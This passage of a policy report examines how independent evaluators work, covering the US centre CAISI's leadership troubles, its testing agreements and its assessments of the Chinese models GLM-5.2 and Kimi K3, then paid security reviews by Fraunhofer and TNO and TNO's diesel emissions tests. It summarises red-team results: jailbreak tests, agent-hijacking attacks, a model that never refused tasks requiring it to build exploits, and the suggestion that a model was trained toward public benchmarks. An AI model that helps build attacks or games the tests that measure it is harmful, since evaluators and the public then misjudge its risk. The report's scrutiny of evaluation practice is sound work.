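It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman has since run the centre while also directing NIST, and in November it still had no permanent head.

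Burns had just left Anthropic and would have had to stay out of decisions about its models, which was a reasonable objection. But Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If that is right, the government dismissed the head of its evaluator partly because of a quarrel with one of the companies it evaluates, and any successor would have reason to worry about displeasing the White House.

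### What the agreements provide

Five developers have agreed to let the centre test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit directives from the commerce secretary.

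The government does not appear to have published the texts of the agreements, so outsiders can't tell how long before release the centre gets a model, whether it ever sees weights or training records, how much notice a company must give to withdraw, or who decides what the centre may publish. The Commerce Department removed the web page describing the three new agreements in the month they were announced, without explaining why.

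For a comparison it published in July, the centre tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. The centre sent its questions to the companies' cloud services, so it had black-box access to less protected versions of the models. This is still considerably better than using the public chat window.

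The centre may also gain some influence through government purchasing. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement.

### The 30-day testing window

In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release, based on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The government may have a powerful new model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. That limited release may come well before the public one. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the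 lobbying firm BGR.

The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, rather than CAISI, in charge of a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The three agencies also set the threshold above which a model is covered. They only have to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director.

The agencies had 60 days. On 3 August an official said the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished. Since then there has been no public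 sign that it has been released or that any developer has given the government a model under its terms. In September Trump also asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by November the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

CAISI's full assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out 31 days after the model's release, and its much narrower assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, came out after a week. Thirty days would therefore be enough for a thorough set of benchmarks, but would leave the developer little time to fix any faults before the trusted partners received the model.

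### The assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is its most recent full report on such a model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

The table gives the results of six of the nine capability tests, in percent. Higher scores mean greater ability.

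| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks on browser software | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
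| GPQA Diamond: graduate science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives a vulnerable version of this software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches, from crashing the software to running any code the attacker chooses.

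To combine different tests into one measure, CAISI borrowed a method from the scoring of school examinations. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model succeeds is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>).

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, then rescaled them so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91 percent of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which places GLM-5.2 about six months behind the American frontier. On a separate scale for cyber tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

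The "six months behind" estimate depends on the mix of tests. GLM-5.2 nearly matches the American models in science and mathematics, where all of them score close to the maximum, but gets only about half of Mythos Preview's score on PortBench.

PortBench also matters because CAISI has kept it private. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai's training may have prepared the model for the public tests, though the figures only partly support this explanation. GPT-5.5's odds of success are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public SWE-Bench Verified and about five times on PortBench, but Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both. Whatever the explanation, a buyer who relied on Z.ai's claim would have expected too much of GLM-5.2.

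GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results in CAISI's tests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. But the model never refused during ten tasks that required it to build attacks step by step. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so this result shows how readily the model answers but not how useful its answers would be.

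Some results were good for Z.ai. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent with simulated emails and documents. CAISI also thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release. But it warned that anyone who runs an open model can remove its safeguards altogether.

### Measurement and trade policy

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business, and its recent reports on named models concern Chinese competitors. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes Z.ai's revenue and stock market value, which are useful for tracking a competitor but irrelevant to the model's safety. In a letter to the White House, Republican senator Budd (2026) praised CAISI's work on DeepSeek for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". When the Kimi K3 assessment appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof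 of American leadership.

The choice of comparison can also favour American products without anyone falsifying results. In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models with no added filters, because people would normally encounter them that way. But all four American models in these tests were closed, while the Chinese models were open, so some of the apparent difference between countries may be a difference between closed and open models. Including an open American model would have helped to separate the two.

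CAISI's best defence is that others can check much of its work. It described its settings and budgets, gave margins of error, and used several public benchmarks. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat those tests. In the mathematics tests, CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10 percent, which reduced the measured American lead. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 separately and found that open models had narrowed the gap with closed ones in cyber tasks during 2026.

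The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes noted that the network had no active defenders and that they had run only a selection of tests.

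That assessment also gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench. Six days earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4 percent, with a margin of 0.9. The difference does not affect the ranking, and a small change in the setup could account for it, but CAISI did not explain it. Readers know about it only because both figures are public.

Outsiders cannot repeat the private tests, including PortBench and the tests of safeguards, so readers have to trust CAISI for those results, as they do NIST for its face recognition tests. The British institute's involvement in the Kimi K3 assessment makes CAISI's results easier to trust there than in the GLM-5.2 assessment.

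The capability scores look credible, and the larger problem is which results the public sees. If CAISI publishes weaknesses in Chinese models but not comparable assessments of American ones, readers will get a distorted picture even if every report is accurate.

### Control by the government

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Budd asked the White House to let the centre resume, arguing that open findings help other researchers. The ban cannot have been complete, because CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. Both served the government's interest in measuring its lead over China. Since updating the Kimi K3 assessment in August, the centre appears not to have published another assessment of a named model, and ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST still issues the centre's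 guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people attempt dangerous tasks.

The restrictions have not always protected American companies or embarrassed Chinese ones. Trump's AI plan called for the centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick that the latest evaluations no longer included such results. Nobody has publicly explained the change, though it might be sensible if the centre wanted to concentrate on cyber and biological risks.

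Classification is a more lasting problem. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides when to share the cyber assessments with developers and researchers. NIST's experience with the NSA's random-number generator is a good reason not to leave that decision to the NSA alone.

Two former officials told ABC News that the centre's staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more attention and money. It could equally let political advisers see a bad result for a favoured company before anyone else, and soften or suppress it.

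Expert findings already have limited influence. In June the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and later helped restore access. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model involved only days before it went offline, but presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had much more influence over the decision. Transformer also notes that Anthropic's safety reports on these models and OpenAI's on GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The British institute's larger budget may explain this, but CAISI may also have passed on findings that the companies did not publish.

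### Dependence on companies

CAISI does not depend on fees from the developers it tests, so it avoids the commercial pressure that LNE and Fraunhofer face. It still needs the developers' permission, because no law requires them to hand over a model or act on a finding. A company that disliked the centre's work could stop cooperating, though it might hesitate to offend a government that can block its exports. That threat gives the government power over companies, but it does not protect CAISI, which may lose access to models because of a dispute unrelated to testing.

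The centre also relies on companies for some of its tests. In October, Scale AI, which builds AI tests for governments and businesses, published DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and the best model answered about 67 percent of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

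The partnership gave a small centre expertise it might have struggled to hire. The government chose the subject, and Scale kept the questions secret. But Scale hopes to build similar tests in other fields and works for private companies, so readers would need to know whether any of the tested developers are its clients. Scale, not the centre, announced the results, at a time when the centre had largely stopped publishing its own.

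### What Congress could change

In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million and require frontier developers to use independent auditors licensed by the centre. Some lawmakers have discussed placing the centre in the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon, since the Commerce Department's commitment to economic growth can conflict with safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded laboratory instead, on the grounds that no existing federal body has enough flexibility, scale and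 technical depth.

More money would help the centre hire staff and test more thoroughly, and a legal basis would make it harder to abolish, but neither would stop a future White House from suppressing a report. Moving the centre to the Pentagon would only replace commercial interests with military ones. Congress could address the problem more directly by protecting the director from dismissal without cause and requiring the centre to publish at least a summary of every evaluation on a fixed timetable, whether the model is American or Chinese.

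## Two security reviews paid for by the system's operator

The White House can stop CAISI from publishing an assessment. A client who pays for a review can influence it much earlier, by deciding what the reviewers examine and by reading their draft. In 2024, Fraunhofer did a paid security review of Germany's electronic patient record for gematik, the company responsible for the record's design. In 2008, TNO did one of the Dutch public transport card for the company that ran it. Neither system was an AI model, but outside researchers soon tested both, so their results can be compared with the institutes' findings.

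### Fraunhofer's review of the patient record

gematik belongs mostly to the German health ministry. It writes the specifications for the patient record, while health insurers and their contractors run the servers. Insured people have a record unless they object, so a flaw in the design can affect more than 70 million people.

Before the launch, gematik hired Fraunhofer's Institute for Secure Information Technology (SIT). The project began on 8 May 2024 and took about three months. Fraunhofer SIT reviewed gematik's documents, including twelve sets of requirements, to check whether the design was consistent and free of formal security gaps. It did not test a running system. Its report is public, in one file with gematik's covering letter (*Begleitschreiben zum Abschlussbericht*). In the letter gematik calls Fraunhofer an independent body, while the report's title page lists gematik as project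 partner.

The reviewers first worked out who might attack the record and how. They then used AI to sort gematik's requirements into groups. One group contained 13 requirements for encrypted connections to a single service, which a person could compare with the rules for other services. A second tool, called gematik-GPT, searched the specifications and answered questions with references to the original text. Steven Arzt of Fraunhofer SIT told heise online, in *Expert opinion on electronic patient files*, that the team had checked all of the AI's results and that this was still faster than working entirely by hand.

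People, not the software, judged whether the requirements were adequate. The sorting helped them find seven inconsistencies in the documents. It is good for finding rules that contradict each other, but it is much less likely to reveal a danger that no rule covers.

### How Fraunhofer calculated the chance of an attack

Fraunhofer drew the possible attacks as trees. Each tree starts at the top with the attacker's goal, such as reading a patient's record, and branches down into the ways of reaching that goal and then into the individual steps. The reviewers gave each step a probability of success between 0 and 1 and combined the probabilities with three rules.

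Suppose an attacker wants to get in through a doctor's practice. One route requires both a practice card, which the attacker can get with a probability of 0.6, and a password, which the attacker can get with a probability of 0.5. The other route is to exploit a fault in the practice's software, which succeeds with a probability of 0.4. The numbers are invented.

| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
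| Both steps are necessary (AND) | *xy* | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Either route is enough (OR) | *x* + *y* − *xy* | 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.58 |
| A countermeasure stops a share *y* of attacks | *x*(1 − *y*) | 0.58 × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.15 |

On Fraunhofer's scale, 0.58 is "medium" and 0.15 is "low". But if the countermeasure stopped only a quarter of attacks, the result would be about 0.44, which is still "medium". The final category can therefore depend on a guess about how well one safeguard works. Fraunhofer acknowledged that its data allowed only broad categories.

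The rules also treat the steps as independent. But an attacker skilled enough to manage one step will probably manage the next, so the AND rule tends to give a figure that is too low, and the OR rule one that is too high.

Fraunhofer calculated that outside attackers, such as hackers and criminals, had a 0.73 chance of reading a record without permission, 0.72 of altering one, 0.76 of deleting one and 0.87 of making one unavailable. All four are "high" on its scale. They are less alarming than they look, because adding routes to a tree raises the total even when each route is difficult. The tree for reading a record has seven main branches. If each had a chance of only 0.17, which Fraunhofer would call "low", the total would be 1 − 0.83<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.73.

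The table of results also shows outsiders having no chance of discovering illnesses, which looks like a mistake. Anyone who can read a record can see which illnesses are in it, and Fraunhofer's tree for discovering illnesses includes reading the record as one route, so an outsider's chance should be at least 0.73.

### From 21 weaknesses to "secure"

Fraunhofer found 21 weaknesses and rated 4 high, 6 medium and 11 low. It considered the architecture adequate but wanted much better protection against insiders. Three of the four high-rated weaknesses concerned people with privileged access: nobody had clearly divided responsibility for the backups of the master keys, a single employee of an operator might be able to make records unavailable, and the companies that wrote the software had no prescribed process for developing it securely. The fourth was that operators had up to 72 hours at weekends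 and on public holidays to assess a newly discovered flaw.

gematik's covering letter is more cheerful. In it, gematik explains that the basic architecture protects against many potential threats and that the reviewers found specific weaknesses "in kleinerem Umfang" (on a smaller scale), which it would fix. It gives neither the number of weaknesses nor their ratings. It also refers to "test activities", although Fraunhofer had only studied documents.

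According to heise online, gematik then announced the result as "The ePA for everyone is secure" (ePA is the German abbreviation for the record). It later told the site that the record was "fundamentally secure in the areas tested". The second version is more accurate, but few patients would know which areas those were. Fraunhofer made the optimistic reading easier by leaving the probabilities out of both its management summary and its conclusion. Still, readers could compare the announcement with the report because gematik published the report in full.

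The treatment of foreign governments is the clearest example of a client's control over scope. Fraunhofer rated their relevance as attackers "high" because they have money, skilled staff and an interest in confidential information about citizens. In the same section, it recorded that, after consultation with gematik, the project would treat attacks by governments as not relevant. The report's rules assign a success probability of zero to any attacker who does not appear in an attack tree.

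Such a limit is reasonable in some respects, since protection against a determined intelligence service is very expensive and a three-month study cannot cover everything. But medical records can be used to blackmail officials, and gematik's announcement did not mention the exclusion. gematik also set the security goals that Fraunhofer had to examine. One goal was that *individual* insiders at an operator must not be able to see medical data, which does not address two insiders working together. Fraunhofer itself left out most cooperation between different kinds of attacker because it considered this too complex.

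Some dangers fell outside gematik's responsibility. If a patient objects to having a record, the insurer deletes it, so someone can destroy another person's medical history by filing a false objection. Fraunhofer found no minimum security checks for objections. According to heise online, gematik replied that the procedure was not part of its specification.

### The Chaos Computer Club's findings

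In December 2024, four months after Fraunhofer finished, the security researchers Bianca Kastl and Martin Tschirsich presented their own findings at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association. They had obtained valid credentials for medical practices through weaknesses in how the health system issues and handles its cards. They had also found a flaw that would, in principle, have let someone with such credentials open any record in the system without the patient's health card.

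gematik replied that the attacks were technically possible but unlikely in practice, because an attacker would have to meet several conditions and would be committing a crime. The first argument was not very convincing once two researchers had obtained the credentials themselves. gematik did add safeguards before the record became available nationwide on 29 April 2025. A day later it became public that the club's researchers had got round one of them, and gematik suspended the procedure they had used. Graz University of Technology later reviewed the record as well. A second reviewer is most useful for the parts that the first one left out, which in this case included the issuing of cards.

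Fraunhofer had come closer to identifying the problem than gematik's announcement suggested. Fraunhofer warned in the conclusion of its report that one badly protected computer system in a medical practice was enough to cause a loss of data, even for patients never treated there. It recommended security requirements for these systems, which had none. The report's attack tree for practices lists no countermeasures, while the tree for the record's protected servers lists many. Anyone at gematik who read the report carefully in August therefore knew that the practices were a weak point.

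### TNO and the Dutch transport card

The OV-chipkaart is a card for paying on Dutch trains, trams, buses and metros. Trans Link Systems (TLS), a joint venture of the country's five largest transport companies, was introducing it in 2008. The standard card contained NXP's Mifare Classic chip, which protected its data with a secret encryption algorithm.

In December 2007 Karsten Nohl, Henryk Plötz and a colleague known as Starbug announced that they had reconstructed the algorithm from images of the chip, according to the UVA Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008). The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that TLS immediately hired TNO, which had analysed the card system's security for TLS in earlier years.

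TNO reported on 16 January 2008 that there was no direct risk, according to the transport ministry's plan for rescuing the card, *Aanvalsplan OV-chipkaart* (Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat, 2008). TNO reasoned that the researchers would need about another six months to finish building a machine to find the cards' keys. In a longer report, which TLS presented on 29 February, TNO concluded that TLS would eventually have to replace the chip but that the need was not urgent. Computable reported that TNO expected the card to last a few more years.

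The chip's keys were 48 bits long, so there were 2<sup>48</sup> (about 281 trillion) possible keys. TNO calculated that advanced equipment could try them all in around nine hours, a figure that Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) quoted two weeks later. That meant testing almost nine billion keys a second, which most fare dodgers could not do.

On 7 March, a week after TLS had presented the report, researchers at Radboud University Nijmegen found weaknesses in the algorithm that made a key relatively easy to recover without trying all the keys. The university's page *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* describes an attack that computes a key within a second and needs very little memory. The junior transport minister told parliament on 14 April, in the Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Verkeer en Waterstaat* (2008), that TNO had done more research and by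 the end of March had accepted that cheaper, faster and simpler attacks existed.

TNO was wrong about how hard the chip was to attack, but it was right that the chip needed replacing, which was expensive news for its client. It was also right that the card could stay in use for years. In February 2010 TLS and the transport companies still saw no economic case for a new card, according to another *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Verkeer en Waterstaat* (2010). A year later, the *Rapportage Fraude met de OV-chipkaart* (2011) confirmed that people could still manipulate the data on the card. More recently, Mobility Payments reported that the card's organisers had again postponed its retirement. The card probably stayed in use partly because TLS analysed every transaction centrally and could block suspicious cards.

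### A review of the review

The Dutch government asked the Information Security Group at Royal Holloway, part of the University of London, to check whether TNO's method was suitable, TNO's report complete and its conclusions well founded. The official Dutch translation of Royal Holloway's review is titled *Contra-expertise beoordeling van de veiligheidsanalyse van de Nederlandse OV-Chipkaart door TNO*.

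The reviewers read TNO's full confidential report as well as the public summary. They saw TLS's internal documents, interviewed both organisations and used unpublished research from Radboud. They thought TNO's general method was right and were impressed by how much it had done in a short time. They agreed that the card needed a new chip, and added that the chip should use an algorithm that independent cryptographers had thoroughly examined.

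TNO and Royal Holloway disagreed on several important points. TNO had left out at least one way of attacking the card, and techniques that made attacks easier with modest equipment. It had also claimed publicly that a copied card would look different from a real one. TNO had been thinking of small circuit boards, but Royal Holloway expected suitable blank cards to come on the market and thought some official designs would be fairly easy to imitate.

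### Who read the drafts

gematik received Fraunhofer's draft on 26 July 2024 and had from 29 July to 4 August to review it. Fraunhofer then spent another week finishing the report. The version history lists the dates of the drafts but not what changed between them, so outsiders cannot tell whether gematik corrected a few technical terms or asked for softer conclusions. The apparent mistake in the table of probabilities survived the review, which suggests that gematik did not check every number.

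Much more is known about Royal Holloway's draft, because the newspaper *Trouw* and the news site Webwereld requested the ministry's documents under the Dutch freedom of information law. Members of parliament then asked for an explanation, and the junior minister gave a chronology in the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Verkeer en Waterstaat* (2008), dated 11 June.

TLS and TNO first saw four pages, to check them for trade secrets. The ministry received the full draft on 3 April. The next morning its officials discussed it with the researchers, and nobody took minutes. That afternoon TLS and TNO could read the draft too, and Royal Holloway sent TLS a copy at the ministry's request. TLS sent its comments on Saturday 5 April, and Royal Holloway delivered the final version on Monday. The letter includes some passages from the draft and the final version side by side.

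| Subject | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| TNO's proposed short-term remedies | The effort "might be better directed towards migrating" to a better card | Their practicality "should be investigated as a matter of urgency" |
| A milestone for planning the new card | Royal Holloway "recommends" January 2009, when the card would become a bigger "attack target" | Royal Holloway "strongly recommends" the same date, without mentioning attacks |
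| What the transport companies must do | They "would be required to present a complete plan" | There should be "a state of preparedness for the migration" |

The first change favoured TLS, because Royal Holloway no longer said that the company's work on remedies for the existing card might be wasted. The other two matter less, because elsewhere in the final version Royal Holloway still warned that the card would attract more attacks after the national launch and described what a full migration plan should contain. The central recommendation, to replace the chip, was the same in both versions.

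Keith Mayes, who was responsible for the review, insisted that it was "totally independent and free from any outside pressure". The junior minister denied that the contacts with TLS had affected the final text. Both may be right, since authors often tone down a draft on their own. But the timing made suspicion reasonable, and without minutes the ministry had no good way to disprove it.

Letting a client read a draft is normal and often useful. The client can correct errors and point out information that would help an attacker. Talking to TNO also improved Royal Holloway's review. The reviewers had read "no acute need" as complacency about replacing the card, until TNO explained that it was counting on the pilot's small scale and its own proposed remedies. An evaluator could keep these benefits and avoid most of the suspicion by publishing the client's comments and its own replies, as NIST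 has promised to do with comments on its draft cryptographic standards. An AI evaluator might have to black out details of an attack but could still disclose that the developer had asked it to change a conclusion.

### Scope, access or judgment?

A review can miss a problem because the client excluded it from the review, because the reviewers could not see enough, or because they misjudged what they saw. Each cause has a different remedy, so it is worth identifying the cause.

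Much of what Fraunhofer missed was outside the scope of its review. None of the twelve sets of requirements dealt with issuing cards to practices or patients, and because Fraunhofer was studying documents, it could not try to obtain a card. Scope explains less of what TNO missed. TNO examined only the consequences of the December announcement, so it left out the disposable paper ticket, which used a different chip. Siekerman and van der Schee (2007), in *Security Evaluation of the disposable OV-chipkaart*, had already examined that ticket at the University of Amsterdam, and a Radboud student later worked out how to clone it. But TNO stated that it had excluded the ticket, and it had previously analysed it for TLS. Its mistakes about the standard card were well within its scope.

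Limited access explains less than one might expect. NXP gave TNO no details of the secret algorithm, so it had to rely on published material. Royal Holloway thought that more information would have reduced the guesswork, but that the lack of it did not greatly lower the report's value, because experts had long known that the key was too short and that the chip depended on secrecy. The Radboud researchers had no help from NXP either. They reconstructed the algorithm by sending the chip faulty login attempts and studying its responses, and NXP later tried and failed to stop them in court from publishing. In Germany, gematik's specifications were public, so Kastl and Tschirsich could read much of what Fraunhofer read. In both countries, people with less official access than the institute found more, largely because they were free to try things out.

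Most of TNO's errors were errors of judgment. Royal Holloway described TNO's approach as "evidence based", meaning that TNO gave most weight to what somebody had already proved or measured. This is usually a virtue, but here it led TNO to judge the risk in the coming years by the best attack known in February. TNO assumed that attackers would resemble one private group building its own equipment, although the publicity was likely to attract teams of specialists. It also based its view of the risk on a small pilot with cheap journeys, when the card was about to go national. Royal Holloway had the advantage of research that appeared after TNO had finished. But TNO itself disapproved of relying on a secret algorithm, and such algorithms already had a reputation for "falling apart" under expert scrutiny, in the words of Royal Holloway's English report (quoted in UVA Security Research Group, *Dutch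 OV-Card's Weaknesses Confirmed*, 2008).

Fraunhofer made errors of judgment too. In its attack tree, a criminal gets a professional's card by stealing or copying it, but researchers had shown at an earlier Chaos Computer Club congress, in 2019, that they could get the system to issue them genuine cards. Fraunhofer could have raised this known danger even if it had no power to test it. It also listed the lack of security requirements for practice software among the 21 weaknesses it found, but not among the four it rated high.

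TNO's nine hours is the time needed to try every key, which is the longest an attack can take on that equipment. Any weakness in the algorithm shortens it. The same caution applies to AI evaluations. If a red team needs 40 hours to get past a model's safeguards, someone with a better method may need ten minutes, and so may everyone else once that person publishes it.

TNO told TLS to replace its chip, and Fraunhofer gave gematik a long list of faults, so nothing in either case suggests that the client paid for a false finding. But each client could choose a question that was more likely to produce a favourable answer, and then announce that answer in its own words. The Dutch government limited that power by paying somebody else to check TNO's work within weeks. Germany got a comparable check only because two researchers decided to do one.

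## TNO's measurements of diesel car emissions

TNO analysed the Dutch transport card for the company that ran it, but it tested diesel cars for the Dutch infrastructure ministry, which sold no cars and wanted to know how much they really polluted. TNO measured a large excess of nitrogen oxides (NOx) years before US regulators accused Volkswagen of cheating in September 2015, but no European authority used those measurements to catch anyone.

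### Why the cars passed

Diesel engines produce much more NOx (nitrogen oxides) than petrol engines. Breaches of EU limits for one of these gases, nitrogen dioxide, contributed to about 72,000 premature deaths in 2012, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017).

Carmakers can feed some exhaust back through the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature, or clean the exhaust afterwards, often by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Both methods have drawbacks. In most of the cars TNO examined, for example, using enough AdBlue would have meant refilling its tank between services.

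Until 2017 the EU approved a car's NOx emissions on the basis of a laboratory test. The car started cold, after at least six hours at 20 to 30°C, and followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers, all of which the manufacturer knew in advance. Cars emitted more NOx on the road than in the laboratory, partly because the test was too gentle and partly because manufacturers tuned the emission controls to its temperatures, speeds and duration. Volkswagen went further and installed software that recognised the test and made the engine run more cleanly during it. EU law banned such "defeat devices" with some exceptions, including one for protecting the engine, and most carmakers later said they relied on these exceptions.

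### Measuring emissions on the road

A portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) samples the exhaust while someone drives the car. It records the NOx concentration and exhaust flow, and multiplies them to get the mass of NOx emitted each second. It then adds up these masses and divides the total by the distance driven.

TNO's equipment weighed about 170 kg and needed a technician in the car, so TNO developed a 10 kg alternative, SEMS, which combines ordinary automotive sensors with an airflow reading from the car's own electronics. Relying on a signal from the product under test is a weakness, so TNO regularly checked SEMS against laboratory results and found it accurate to within about 10 percent in most cases.

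One of the cars was a Mercedes C220, which TNO tested in February 2015. Kadijk, Ligterink and colleagues (2016), in *NOx emissions of Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel passenger cars*, give its result in the official laboratory test as 34 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. The limit under Euro 6, the EU standard then coming into force, was 80. On the road, SEMS recorded an average of 622 over 2,885 km:

- Actual emissions: 2,885 × 622 mg ≈ 1.79 kg
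- Emissions at the legal limit: 2,885 × 80 mg ≈ 0.23 kg

The car emitted almost eight times the limit and 18 times its laboratory figure. The heavier equipment gave a similar average, 665, on shorter trips. TNO estimated that emissions varied by about 30 percent between similar trips, which is far too little to explain the gap.

Mercedes told TNO that the road tests had taken place at 0 to 4°C, when the car reduces its emission controls to protect the engine. TNO found this technically plausible but did not verify it. A BMW 530 averaged only 123 milligrams on the road at 2 to 5°C, so not every diesel pollutes heavily in cold weather, though the BMW had a different engine. The Parliament's inquiry later concluded that the technical limits of emission controls rarely justified such temperature settings.

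### What TNO found, and who knew

TNO has tested vehicles for the Dutch government since 1987. Between 2010 and May 2015 it tested 35 diesel cars built to Euro 6 or the preceding standard, Euro 5. Four months before the scandal, Kadijk, van Mensch and Spreen (2015) reported in *Detailed investigations and real-world emission performance of Euro 6 diesel passenger cars* that all sixteen Euro 6 cars tested by then met the limit in the official test, but that emissions in practice were around 500 milligrams, no better than those of older diesels. However, figures TNO published in 2016 put two cars above the limit in the official test, a Peugeot 308 at 106 and a Volkswagen Passat CC at 98, although TNO did not consider the Passat's test a valid copy of the official one.

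Four of the sixteen were pre-production cars meant for the American market, which TNO tested in 2010, only on rollers. The ministry wanted to know whether early Euro 6 cars deserved a tax break. These four did fairly well, which raised expectations that the production models did not meet.

In 2013 TNO wrote that some emission systems worked under test conditions but were partly switched off on the road for economic reasons, according to DutchNews' *Diesel cars break emission limits in real-world tests* (2015). In July 2015 the junior minister, Mansveld, told parliament that manufacturers set up their diesels to pass laboratory tests and that the cars polluted much more in practice, although cleaner settings were technically possible.

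In a letter of 30 September 2015 (Tweede Kamer, *Schoon en zuinig*, 2015), Mansveld explained who had received TNO's results. TNO sent them first to the ministry, then put its reports on its website and shared them with trade associations and international working groups. It also gave carmakers or their Dutch importers the detailed measurements of their own cars, and it did this with Volkswagen's results too. About 80 people attended a meeting on the subject in June 2015, so the excess emissions themselves were not secret.

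### The warm-engine results

A cold engine normally pollutes more than a warm one. TNO used to estimate the extra pollution by running the official test once from a cold start and once from a warm start, then subtracting the warm-start result from the cold-start result. It stopped using this calculation when Euro 5 diesels began to emit more from a warm start than from a cold one.

The table gives NOx in milligrams per kilometre for five of the models. The road figures are averages over all trips.

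| Model | Limit | Official test, cold start | Same test, warm start | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VW Passat (2011) | 180 | 112 | 574 | 738 |
| VW Polo | 180 | 161 | 319 | 643 |
| Audi Q7 | 80 | 58 | 214 | 412 |
| Mercedes C220 | 80 | 34 | 27 | 622 |
| BMW 530 | 80 | 28 | 28 | 123 |

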